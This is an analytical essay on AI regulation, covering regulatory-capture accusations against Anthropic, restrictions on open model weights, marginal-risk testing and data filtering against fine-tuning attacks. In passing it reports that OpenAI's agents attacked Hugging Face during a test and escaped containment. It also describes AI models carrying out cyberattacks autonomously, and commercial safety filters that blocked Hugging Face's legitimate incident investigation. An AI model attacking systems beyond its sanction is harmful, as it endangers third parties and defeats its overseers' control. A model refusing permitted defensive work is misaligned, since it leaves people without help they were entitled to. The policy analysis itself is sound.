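AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent a combined $250 million, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Their candidates won every safe race, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Their overall win rate is therefore a poor measure of their influence.

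The donations are good evidence that many investors want lighter rules, but weaker evidence that they will get them. Still, spending can influence legislators even when it doesn't win a race. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided" regulation, and one of Wei's interviewees said that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A state legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on the Bores race might hesitate to sponsor a similar bill, even if, as Bores told The Intercept, the spending drew more attention to AI as an issue.

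### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack perplexing. He said that the company had supported SB 53 only because Congress was slow to act, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. He compared the law to labels on food and medicine, and argued that modest rules now could prevent a harsh reaction like the one that restricted nuclear power.

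Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, answered more specifically that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. The second point is weaker, because most of those start-ups build products on Anthropic's models, and a company can value such customers while hoping that nobody trains a competing model.

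Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". His firm, Greylock, has invested in the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks replied by attacking Hoffman's political donations. Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks's reply. We can learn little about SB 53 from Hoffman's praise or Musk's support for Sacks.

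Sacks's charge does not fit SB 53 well, because the law put its main duties on Anthropic and its largest competitors. He also overstated Anthropic's role, since legislators had written SB 1047 without its endorsement. His charge would be more convincing against a future law that had a lower threshold or required a licence. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar charge against Amodei's June 2026 proposal, arguing that only rich companies could afford the independent testing he wants. But the proposal applied only to developers with large revenue or research spending, so the objection depends on legislators dropping or lowering those thresholds.

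The argument resumed in August 2026 after Gavin Baker, an investor, appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. He later wrote that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, and that models would be held up awaiting approval while China pressed ahead.

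Amodei replied in a post on X that people in Silicon Valley too readily equate regulation with capture. He wrote that fair institutions can spread power more widely, as courts protect people who would fare badly under mob justice. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. As examples, he cited the thresholds in the California bills and stricter tests for frontier models than for those further behind. He also cited the employees' letter on pacing, which Anthropic would like governments to implement by slowing only the best models.

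Amodei described the California bills too generously when he wrote that they "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. SB 53 still imposes reporting duties, though lighter ones, on smaller companies that train frontier models. SB 1047 had no revenue exemption, so a start-up that had raised enough for a $100 million training run would have had to comply in full. Amodei did say that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's lower threshold.

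His argument about challengers also has a gap. In the same post he supported testing open-weight models once they get closer to the frontier. Safety is a good reason for this, because a model near the frontier can do similar damage whoever makes it. But it means that the proposals would give a distant follower an advantage, then remove much of it just as the follower became a serious competitor.

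Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, accepted part of Sacks's premise but rejected his conclusion. Large restaurant chains in San Francisco probably comply with health rules more easily than small restaurants do, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and its residents are better off with the rules. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars, and an AI market with five developers has much less competition to lose.

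### Capture through weak rules

Many researchers who study the industry's influence consider weak regulation the more common form of capture, with companies delaying laws, narrowing them or persuading governments to accept voluntary promises. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent kinds were attempts to shape public discussion and ways of evading existing law, such as contentious readings of copyright or privacy rules. Companies and governments most often justified them by arguing that regulation stifles innovation.

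These counts show what journalists report, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the counts don't measure how much capture occurs. Their definition is also broad enough to include breaking copyright law, which most people would not call regulatory capture. The study is more useful as a catalogue of industry tactics than as proof that they work.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) explains how safety research can help companies avoid regulation, using a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu. Some technologies help a company avoid an existing law, as when it trains on synthetic data to try to escape rules about personal information. Others influence which laws governments make next. For example, a company develops tests for dangerous capabilities and promises to take precautions if a model fails them. Because the company designed the tests, officials treat it as the authority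 on what is dangerous, and its voluntary promise begins to look like a substitute for a law.

Yew and Judge quote both leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said in 2023 that the US government should help develop the "nascent" practice of evaluating risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote during the debate on SB 1047 that the immaturity of such tests was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere.

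One check on Amodei's argument is whether his company dropped it once the tests improved, and Anthropic did in June 2026, when he called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His earlier objection may still have done harm, since it helped to weaken SB 1047 in 2024, two years before he thought it was time for binding rules.

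The companies' record fits lobbying for weak rules better than lobbying for rules that hurt small rivals. But defeating a bill is capture only if the public would have been better off with the bill, and people with no stake in AI companies disagreed about SB 1047. Anyone who blames its veto on capture has to show that the law would have made people safer at a reasonable cost, just as Sacks has to show that SB 53 harms start-ups without making anyone safer.

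Accusations of capture can also lead to weak regulation. Wei and colleagues cite the sociologist Laura Adler's 2021 study of Boston, where the claim that taxi companies had captured their regulator helped to justify loosening the rules for ride-hailing companies such as Uber. Sacks's accusation could have a similar effect if it persuaded Congress to override state laws without replacing them.

Marcus's warning in 2023 combined the two kinds of capture, weak rules and barriers to entry. A law could require audits that burden small developers and still be weak if the largest companies decided what the auditors checked. A legislator could therefore oppose both kinds, and would want demanding tests that the companies did not write, applied only to developers whose models could cause serious harm.

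## Restrictions on releasing model weights

Tests are most useful when the developer can act on the results. If a test finds a dangerous fault in a closed model after release, the company can fix the model, suspend users who exploit the fault or withdraw the product. A developer that has published the weights can't take any of these steps for copies people have already downloaded.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, and users can modify them more deeply and run them on their own machines. Developers can't take them back or see what people do with them.

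Most of the benefits come from the same properties. A hospital can adapt a model to its patients' records without sending those records to another company. Researchers can switch off safety filters to study toxic speech. They can also repeat an experiment years later, which they can't do once a company has retired a closed model. A start-up can build on a model it could not have paid to train. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training Llama 2, an open-weight family from Meta, at about $6 million.

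Safety and competition conflict more directly over open weights than over audits or disclosure. A government can exempt a small developer from an audit or help pay for it, but a subsidy can't enable a developer to recall model weights after releasing them.

### Duties that a publisher of weights can't meet

A law can stop people from publishing weights without mentioning them, if it requires the kind of control that a publisher gives up.

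If developers had to pay for any harm people caused with their models, including modified copies, a closed provider could refuse suspicious requests, close accounts and raise its prices to cover the remaining risk. With $1 billion in annual revenue and $20 million in expected claims a year, it could cover them with a 2 percent price rise. A developer that gives its model away can't raise prices or reduce the risk after release, and it could face claims for as long as anyone keeps a copy. A company as rich as Meta might accept that, but a university probably wouldn't.

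The case for liability is that without it, a publisher pays nothing for harm to strangers and has too little reason to prevent it. A milder rule would make a publisher pay only if it had been careless. It could then defend itself by showing that it had tested the model thoroughly, though a court might decide that publishing the model was itself careless.

Liability can also fall on companies that run a model for others. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Few companies could honestly give that guarantee for a model they had not trained, so the requirement might have worked much like a ban.

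**A duty to be able to shut the model down** is harder to meet for a developer that publishes its weights. A closed provider can switch off its own servers, and Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026 after the government objected to a flaw. A publisher can only ask download sites to remove the file. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, but someone posted the weights online within about a week. The final text of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Publishers could have complied, but the duty would not have covered a copy on a criminal's computer.

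**Monitoring users.** Every request to a closed model passes through servers the provider controls, so the provider can look for signs of misuse. The publisher of an open-weight model can't see how people use the model on their own or rented machines. Kapoor and colleagues note that specialised hosting companies do know which models they are running, so a law could require them to monitor users.

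Hosts are a more useful point of control for the largest models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. At one byte per parameter, storing the weights alone takes about 20 data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own such machines, though they can rent them from a company that doesn't vet its customers, or use a smaller model.

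### The marginal-risk test

Whether such duties are worth their cost depends on how much danger open weights add. Marginal risk is the risk a released model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. A model that explains how a dangerous virus spreads adds little of it if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring it in six steps, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

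1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with older tools or with closed models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

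They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies had not shown that open models made the dangers worse, though the dangers themselves may be real.

Their computer security example is the automated search for weaknesses in software. In early 2024, they judged its marginal risk to be low. The same six steps point to a higher risk at the end of 2026.

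In their account, the threat came from individual hackers, small groups and states. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a more specific threat in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers now use software that lets an AI model carry out much of an attack by itself. They combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to models over the internet. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

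Existing risks and defences have changed less. Hackers had automated tools, some of them free, long before language models. Defenders have always had to cover every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. Companies defend themselves in layers, so that one failure doesn't expose everything, and they pay outsiders to report flaws. The NCSC thinks standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It also found the new attack programs easy to detect, though future ones might be harder to detect.

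The fourth step has changed most. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case of malicious users successfully automating this search with an open model. The NCSC has now seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It says the weaknesses are not new and that attackers have gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. That can still add a great deal of harm, because a criminal whose attacks cost a tenth as much can attempt ten times as many for the same money. But the NCSC's warning covers both open models and resold access, and doesn't show how many attackers would have managed without open weights. If resellers could have supplied all of them, restricting open weights would have prevented little.

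The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 for a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported that the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none. Yet Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The NCSC is mainly concerned about organisations that neglect basic security, and a closed model's ability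 to break into better-defended systems as well makes little difference to them. Kimi K3's failure to achieve full exploits was also only briefly reassuring, since its successor did about as well as Anthropic's June model in AISI's December tests.

Open-weight models can also provide new defences, because defenders can run them too. Hugging Face used them to help fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. The 2024 judgement of low risk assumed that such uses would favour defenders, whom Kapoor and colleagues expected to have better access to the newest tools. But David Chismon, a British government specialist who co-wrote the NCSC post, warned recently that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

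The marginal risk of open models in hacking is probably no longer low, but nobody has measured it. To measure it, investigators would have to record which model each attacker used and whether the attacker had an alternative.

The test can also support action, as it does for fake sexual images of real people. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in these images, because users can train an open image model to depict a particular person and easily remove its safeguards. Many of these models could already run on a phone or laptop, so it was too late to stop their spread. But the researchers thought governments and websites could still act against versions made to produce such images and against the images themselves.

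Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also leave out scenarios in which AI takes over. The choice of baseline is another problem, because every release may look harmless if regulators compare it with the open models already available. Ten releases that each add 5 percent to the risk together raise it by 63 percent. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date.

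### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Safety and openness would conflict less if developers could publish weights that stay safe after others modify them. Developers usually add safeguards at the end of training, and users can undo most of them with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, which is further training on new text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

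The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons. One version of the filter deleted all the flagged documents, which were between 8 and 10 percent of the total. In another, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Running the whole filter took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

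The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered one on questions about weapons-related biology, and about as well on everything else tested. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models remained resistant to learning the material, a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary text didn't give them the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a rival method that suppresses knowledge after training. Teaching the models false biology as an additional safeguard mostly failed.

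These step counts are less reassuring when converted to money. An attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour, and used less than 0.1 percent as much text as the original training. A state or a well-funded group could spend thousands of times more, and *Deep Ignorance* doesn't establish how much it would take to restore the knowledge.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The rival method helped against that, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can already find the documents may gain little from the model. They tested the models with mostly multiple-choice questions on harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, so the scores don't show whether anyone could build a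 weapon. The models were also tiny by current standards, with about a four-hundredth of Kimi K3's parameters.

Filtering training data would probably help less against hacking, where the evidence of misuse is now stronger. A developer can remove most text about dangerous biological viruses and still have a useful general model. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing it, and few customers would want a model that knew little about programming.

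Still, filtering is cheap, which matters for the charge of capture. The filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $9,000 at the same $3 per chip-hour, though a bigger training set would cost more to filter. Small developers could keep publishing weights under a rule that required filtering, but not under a duty to shut down every copy.

### From the 2024 recommendation to the proposed bans

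In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to study open weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The agency recommended against restricting the release of weights at that time. It concluded that the evidence did not show that restrictions were necessary, or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence on marginal risk, and to act if the risk became serious enough, possibly by limiting access to weights.

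President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to publish open models. CAISI's assessments now supply some of the evidence the Commerce Department asked for. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. The framework explicitly does not apply to open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If anything, this policy favours open developers over closed ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

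Parts of the same administration have nevertheless tried to keep Chinese open models out of the United States. Besides the order on hosting, Axios lists three ideas from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access to their models without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an official warning against using the models.
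- Commerce circulated draft rules against the models under its powers to protect supply chains.

Officials who disliked regulation stopped all of them. Some of those officials have since left, and Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026. White House officials said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by copying the abilities of Anthropic's most powerful model through distillation, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

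By November the administration was considering a milder measure, which would require American companies that use Chinese models, as Airbnb does for customer service, to disclose this on their websites. Three people described the plan to Reuters, whose report ChinaTechNews reprinted as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). They said the plan was meant to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

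An American ban would do little against the attacks the NCSC describes, because criminals who have already downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it. The better safety argument is that a Chinese model might contain a hidden flaw that exposes the companies running it. That could justify keeping such models out of power stations or government offices, but hardly out of every business in the country. A ban would also reduce competition immediately, because American companies use these models to avoid paying what American developers charge. A general ban therefore looks more like protection for incumbents than most of the safety rules critics have attacked do.

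China could do more to prevent misuse by stopping its developers from publishing their next models. Uren writes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights.

### The open letter and its signatories

On 24 July 2026, four days after Axios reported on the revived ban, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. It argues that open models lower prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many more people find and fix flaws. The letter never mentions China, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

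The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, and calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for harms that governments can correct afterwards, but it works badly for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because by the time the harm is demonstrated, nobody can withdraw the weights. The signatories have a stronger argument when they say that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

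Many of them have money at stake. In Stigler's terms, an open-weight model is a substitute for a closed one, but people who use it also need chips and computing time. Nvidia sells the chips, and Microsoft, Dell and IBM sell computers or computing services. When a model is free, customers can spend more of their budget on running it. Nvidia also gains from closed models, whose developers are among its largest customers, but it would rather sell to thousands of buyers than depend on a few that can design their own chips.

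| Group | Examples among the signatories | Main commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and computer makers | Nvidia, AMD, Dell | More organisations running their own models |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Microsoft, Amazon, Together AI | Renting out machines to run models that others trained |
| Open-weight developers | Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | Freedom to publish |
| Businesses that use AI | Uber, DoorDash, Spotify | Lower prices and a choice of supplier |
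| Sellers of closed frontier models | OpenAI, Google | Mixed, since open models compete with their main products |

Some companies have reasons both to support and to oppose restrictions. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, which open models could hurt. American open-weight developers would lose from a general limit on publishing weights but could gain from a ban on Chinese models, which are their strongest competitors.

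OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first but joined over the following weekend, while Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, still without Anthropic.

David Sacks had accused Anthropic of capture the year before, and he now extended the accusation to the leading closed developers. He wrote that they were "already a duopoly" by revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios had written that a ban on open models could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also quoted an unnamed source who said that leading developers or their allies brought the administration a new idea for such a ban every three to five months.

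If that is accurate, it is evidence of motive and an attempt to influence the process. But the source named no company and produced no proposal, and officials had rejected the 2025 ideas that Axios described. OpenAI's signature counts slightly against Sacks, though signing the letter didn't require it to give up anything significant. Anthropic would benefit from a ban, but its refusal to sign is equally consistent with that interest and with a sincere belief that nobody should publish a dangerous model that they can't take back. The text of any proposal the companies made would be more informative, particularly whether it covered all models above some level of danger or only Chinese ones.

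A rule of the first kind has supporters outside the companies. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model, open or closed, for risks in hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and possibly making access to the American market conditional on passing. AISI and CAISI showed that governments can test an open model before anyone can download it when they published their joint evaluation of Kimi K3 a few days before the weights were due. Public testing would also spare small developers much of the expense.

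Even a test that treats all developers alike would be harder for open models to pass. Testers would have to examine an open model with its safeguards removed, because attackers can remove them, but could examine a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place. Two equally capable models could therefore get different results, and the difference would be justified only to the extent that the closed provider's safeguards keep attackers out. Those safeguards appear to fail sometimes, given the illegal resellers described in the NCSC's warning.

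## How open research communities have answered the catastrophic-risk argument

Many of the companies that signed the July letter had money at stake, but non-profit groups were publishing AI models and arguing about their dangers before open weights became a business. These groups have never agreed on how dangerous AI is. Some of the people who took the danger most seriously cited it as their reason for publishing.

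### LAION's public laboratory

LAION, a German non-profit, assembles free training data, including images for models such as Stable Diffusion. On 29 March 2023, the day after the pause letter came out, its *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked governments to build an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The laboratory would have at least 100,000 of the most advanced AI chips. Researchers would run it under the oversight of elected institutions, publish its models and open the training data to other researchers.

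In a presentation, LAION estimated that the laboratory would cost about $5 billion. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the laboratory could have repeated GPT-4's estimated training run in about six days, and so could soon have passed the ceiling proposed in the pause letter.

The petition called slowing research understandable but "untenable", because companies and states would continue in secret while public researchers lost the chance to examine advanced systems. That overstates how much the pause would have hindered those researchers, since hardly any of them could train a model more powerful than GPT-4. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, told Sifted that legislating to slow down was "a lost battle" because models would get more powerful regardless.

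To address the risks, Schuhmann and colleagues proposed that the facility include safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology. Experts would do high-risk work there under democratic rules and publish their findings. But they don't say in the petition who could stop the facility from releasing a model that failed a safety test. LAION wanted the models themselves to be public, whereas a biology laboratory at the highest security level publishes its findings but keeps the virus locked up.

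As a response to industry capture, the proposal has a clear advantage over a licence because it restricts nobody, so it can't raise a small developer's costs. It would have given academics a machine to rival those of the leading companies. LAION's own researchers would have benefited, though much less than a company does by shutting out its competitors.

LAION's petition *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) aimed for 10,000 signatures, according to Analytics India Magazine, and closed with 3,627. Its page shows a submission date of 1 June 2023 but also records that the petitioner never delivered it. LAION's *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* repeated the petition's request for public computing power and also asked that the EU's AI Act exempt open models from some rules meant for closed ones.

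Others proposed public computing for different purposes. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) proposed AI models that public bodies would fund and govern, perhaps as a national service or through institutions like libraries. It presented them as an alternative to both private and open-source AI, so a public model would not necessarily have public weights. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, later urged the EU to pool its resources in a "CERN for AI".

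In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" and compared them to CERN. Each would have about 100,000 chips, the number LAION had asked for. They would be partnerships with industry that served companies as well as researchers, rather than a laboratory that publishes everything it trains. Musk's xAI had already installed that many chips at a single site in 2024. A public laboratory would need new money every year or two to keep up with the companies it was meant to counterbalance.

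### EleutherAI's reasons for releasing models

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a language model whose weights OpenAI had kept private. Stella Biderman, who now leads the group, told the US Senate that the founders thought this secrecy stifled research on the technology's limits and biases. Leahy told VentureBeat that a public release would help academics study such models, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

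In 2021 EleutherAI published three reasons for releasing a large model:

- Some safety research needs the weights of a large model. Nothing terrible had followed from GPT-3, so models of that size were probably safe enough to study, and researchers should use the time before truly dangerous ones arrived.
- OpenAI had done more than 99 percent of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple the method was. Anyone with enough money could now copy it.
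- Withholding models would not protect society from propaganda, which people can produce in other ways. Researchers should study the attacks and develop defences.

The first reason has held up best. EleutherAI counts more than 200 papers from its research, and its Pythia models, released with their intermediate versions, let outsiders study how a model changes during training. But the argument works only for models behind the frontier. EleutherAI could call its copies safe because OpenAI had already built something similar and people had seen what happened, but the first model with a new ability has no such precedent.

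EleutherAI accepted this limit, saying it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters because no one could know what such a system might do. Parameter count turned out to be a poor basis for the limit. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has less than a three-hundredth as many parameters and can already carry out some cyberattacks.

Publishing weights adds more than the second reason implies. EleutherAI's largest early model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 and was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. If a skilled group with donated computers needed that long to get that far, the GPT-3 paper alone had not given everyone access to a comparable model. EleutherAI answered that the worst 1 percent of dangerous actors would cause over 99 percent of the damage and could afford to train their own models. This is plausible for states, but it fits poorly with the criminals Britain's NCSC described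 in November 2026, who use open models partly because the models are cheap.

Leahy later moved to the other side of the debate, while his former colleagues kept releasing models. He left in 2022 to co-found the safety company Conjecture, signed the pause letter a year later, and called on governments to halt the development of human-level AI. In March 2026 he announced that he was joining ControlAI as US director. The group campaigns against superintelligence.

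EleutherAI still describes the technology as "potentially dangerous" and develops safeguards that survive fine-tuning, such as the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Both sides take the danger seriously, but Leahy wants to stop the most powerful systems. EleutherAI thinks independent researchers must be able to study models and that a few companies' employees shouldn't decide the technology's future. Leahy's later view follows fairly naturally from the 2021 reasoning that dangerous models would arrive and that there was time to prepare before they did.

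### Howard's argument that control creates danger

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the fullest case that safety rules could themselves cause a catastrophe. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Howard's argument has five steps.

1. A powerful AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, so nobody can guarantee that people won't misuse it.
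2. A rule that demands safe models therefore forces developers to keep the weights and offer everyone else a restricted service.
3. People with the full model have far more power than users of the service. They can also use it to build better models, so their advantage grows.
4. Everyone else who wants power will train a model, steal one, or take over an organisation that has one. Governments could prevent this only by watching every computer.
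5. Such differences in power lead to oppression or violence, so the rule makes society less safe.

Howard applies this only to a future in which AI becomes immensely powerful. If it doesn't, he thinks the rules would be unnecessary and might cause some regulatory capture, which "would be a shame, but we can live with it".

The first step is true, but the second follows only if the law requires a guarantee. Most safety law requires reasonable precautions. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, and they don't forbid open weights. Howard's inference is much stronger against a licence for frontier models, or against liability for everything a stranger does with a published model.

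The advantage described in the third step is real, but companies have it without any safety rule. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private in 2020 for its own reasons. Publishing weights also closes only part of the gap, because people still need machines to run them. Lambert (2026) writes in *Interconnects*, his newsletter on open models, that computing power is so scarce that hosts charge large margins even on free models. Howard predicted that the advantage would grow, but so far the best open models trail by only a few months.

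The fourth step is in tension with the third. Howard estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which thousands of companies and most governments could afford. If so, power would not rest with a handful of developers. He could reply that rich people and criminals would have full models while the public did not. That would be a bad outcome, but not the monopoly he warns about elsewhere in the essay.

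Howard's claim about surveillance assumes that volunteers could train large models by linking their home computers. Training requires machines to exchange a lot of data, which is slow over ordinary internet connections, and today's leading open models come from companies with data centres. Governments can inspect those data centres without watching every laptop. If algorithms keep improving, training on home computers could become practical, and Howard's claim may yet prove right.

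The last step of Howard's argument is the weakest. He writes that, historically, only violence has undone large differences in power, but parliaments have extended the vote by ordinary legislation, and an American court broke up Standard Oil in 1911. He also argues that there is plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent. If that were right, the dictatorship he fears would be just as remote. The forecast also looks far too low now that Claude writes most of its own code.

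Howard would regulate how people use AI. He would hold them liable for the harm they do with it, require disclosure and sometimes an audit before anyone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and protect the infrastructure itself, such as machines that print DNA. These measures work no matter who owns the model, and they put few burdens on small developers.

But Howard also wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the company had sold the product to anyone. If that test counts as a use, a law on uses would have to cover what developers do inside their own laboratories, which is much of what Howard wanted to avoid.

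He also expects well-meaning users of open models to outnumber and outwit malicious ones. This is reasonable for software, where one person's fix can protect millions of machines within days. It is much less reassuring for an engineered virus, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. If EleutherAI was right that a tiny minority does nearly all the damage, the number of good users matters less than whether they can stop that minority in time.

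### Mozilla's joint statement

On 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The statement concedes that people can abuse open models, but says the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It calls the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warns that hasty regulation of the wrong kind can concentrate power.

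Commercial interest explains only some of the signatures. The signatories included Biderman, Jenia Jitsev of LAION, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. LeCun and Ng also signed, as did three people from Mistral, one from Andreessen Horowitz, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa.

A coalition this broad could agree only on a general statement. It says its signatories hold "sometimes divergent" views on how to manage and release open models, and it doesn't say whether any model would be too dangerous to publish. EleutherAI, which had said it would withhold a sufficiently large model, could therefore sign it alongside people who would publish everything. The statement also rejects the view that proprietary control is the only protection, but few supporters of safety rules hold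 that view, since one can favour audits or incident reports without it.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open models their best example. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data from leaving the company. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let it do the work "without asking anyone's permission". *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, made the same argument.

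This is good evidence that defenders need a capable model without such filters, ideally one they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that everyone should have one. A closed provider could give vetted security teams an unfiltered version, although they might still have to send their data outside their organization. The incident is also evidence against releasing such a model openly, because if OpenAI couldn't contain its own agents, thousands of unknown users would probably do worse with an equally capable model they had downloaded.

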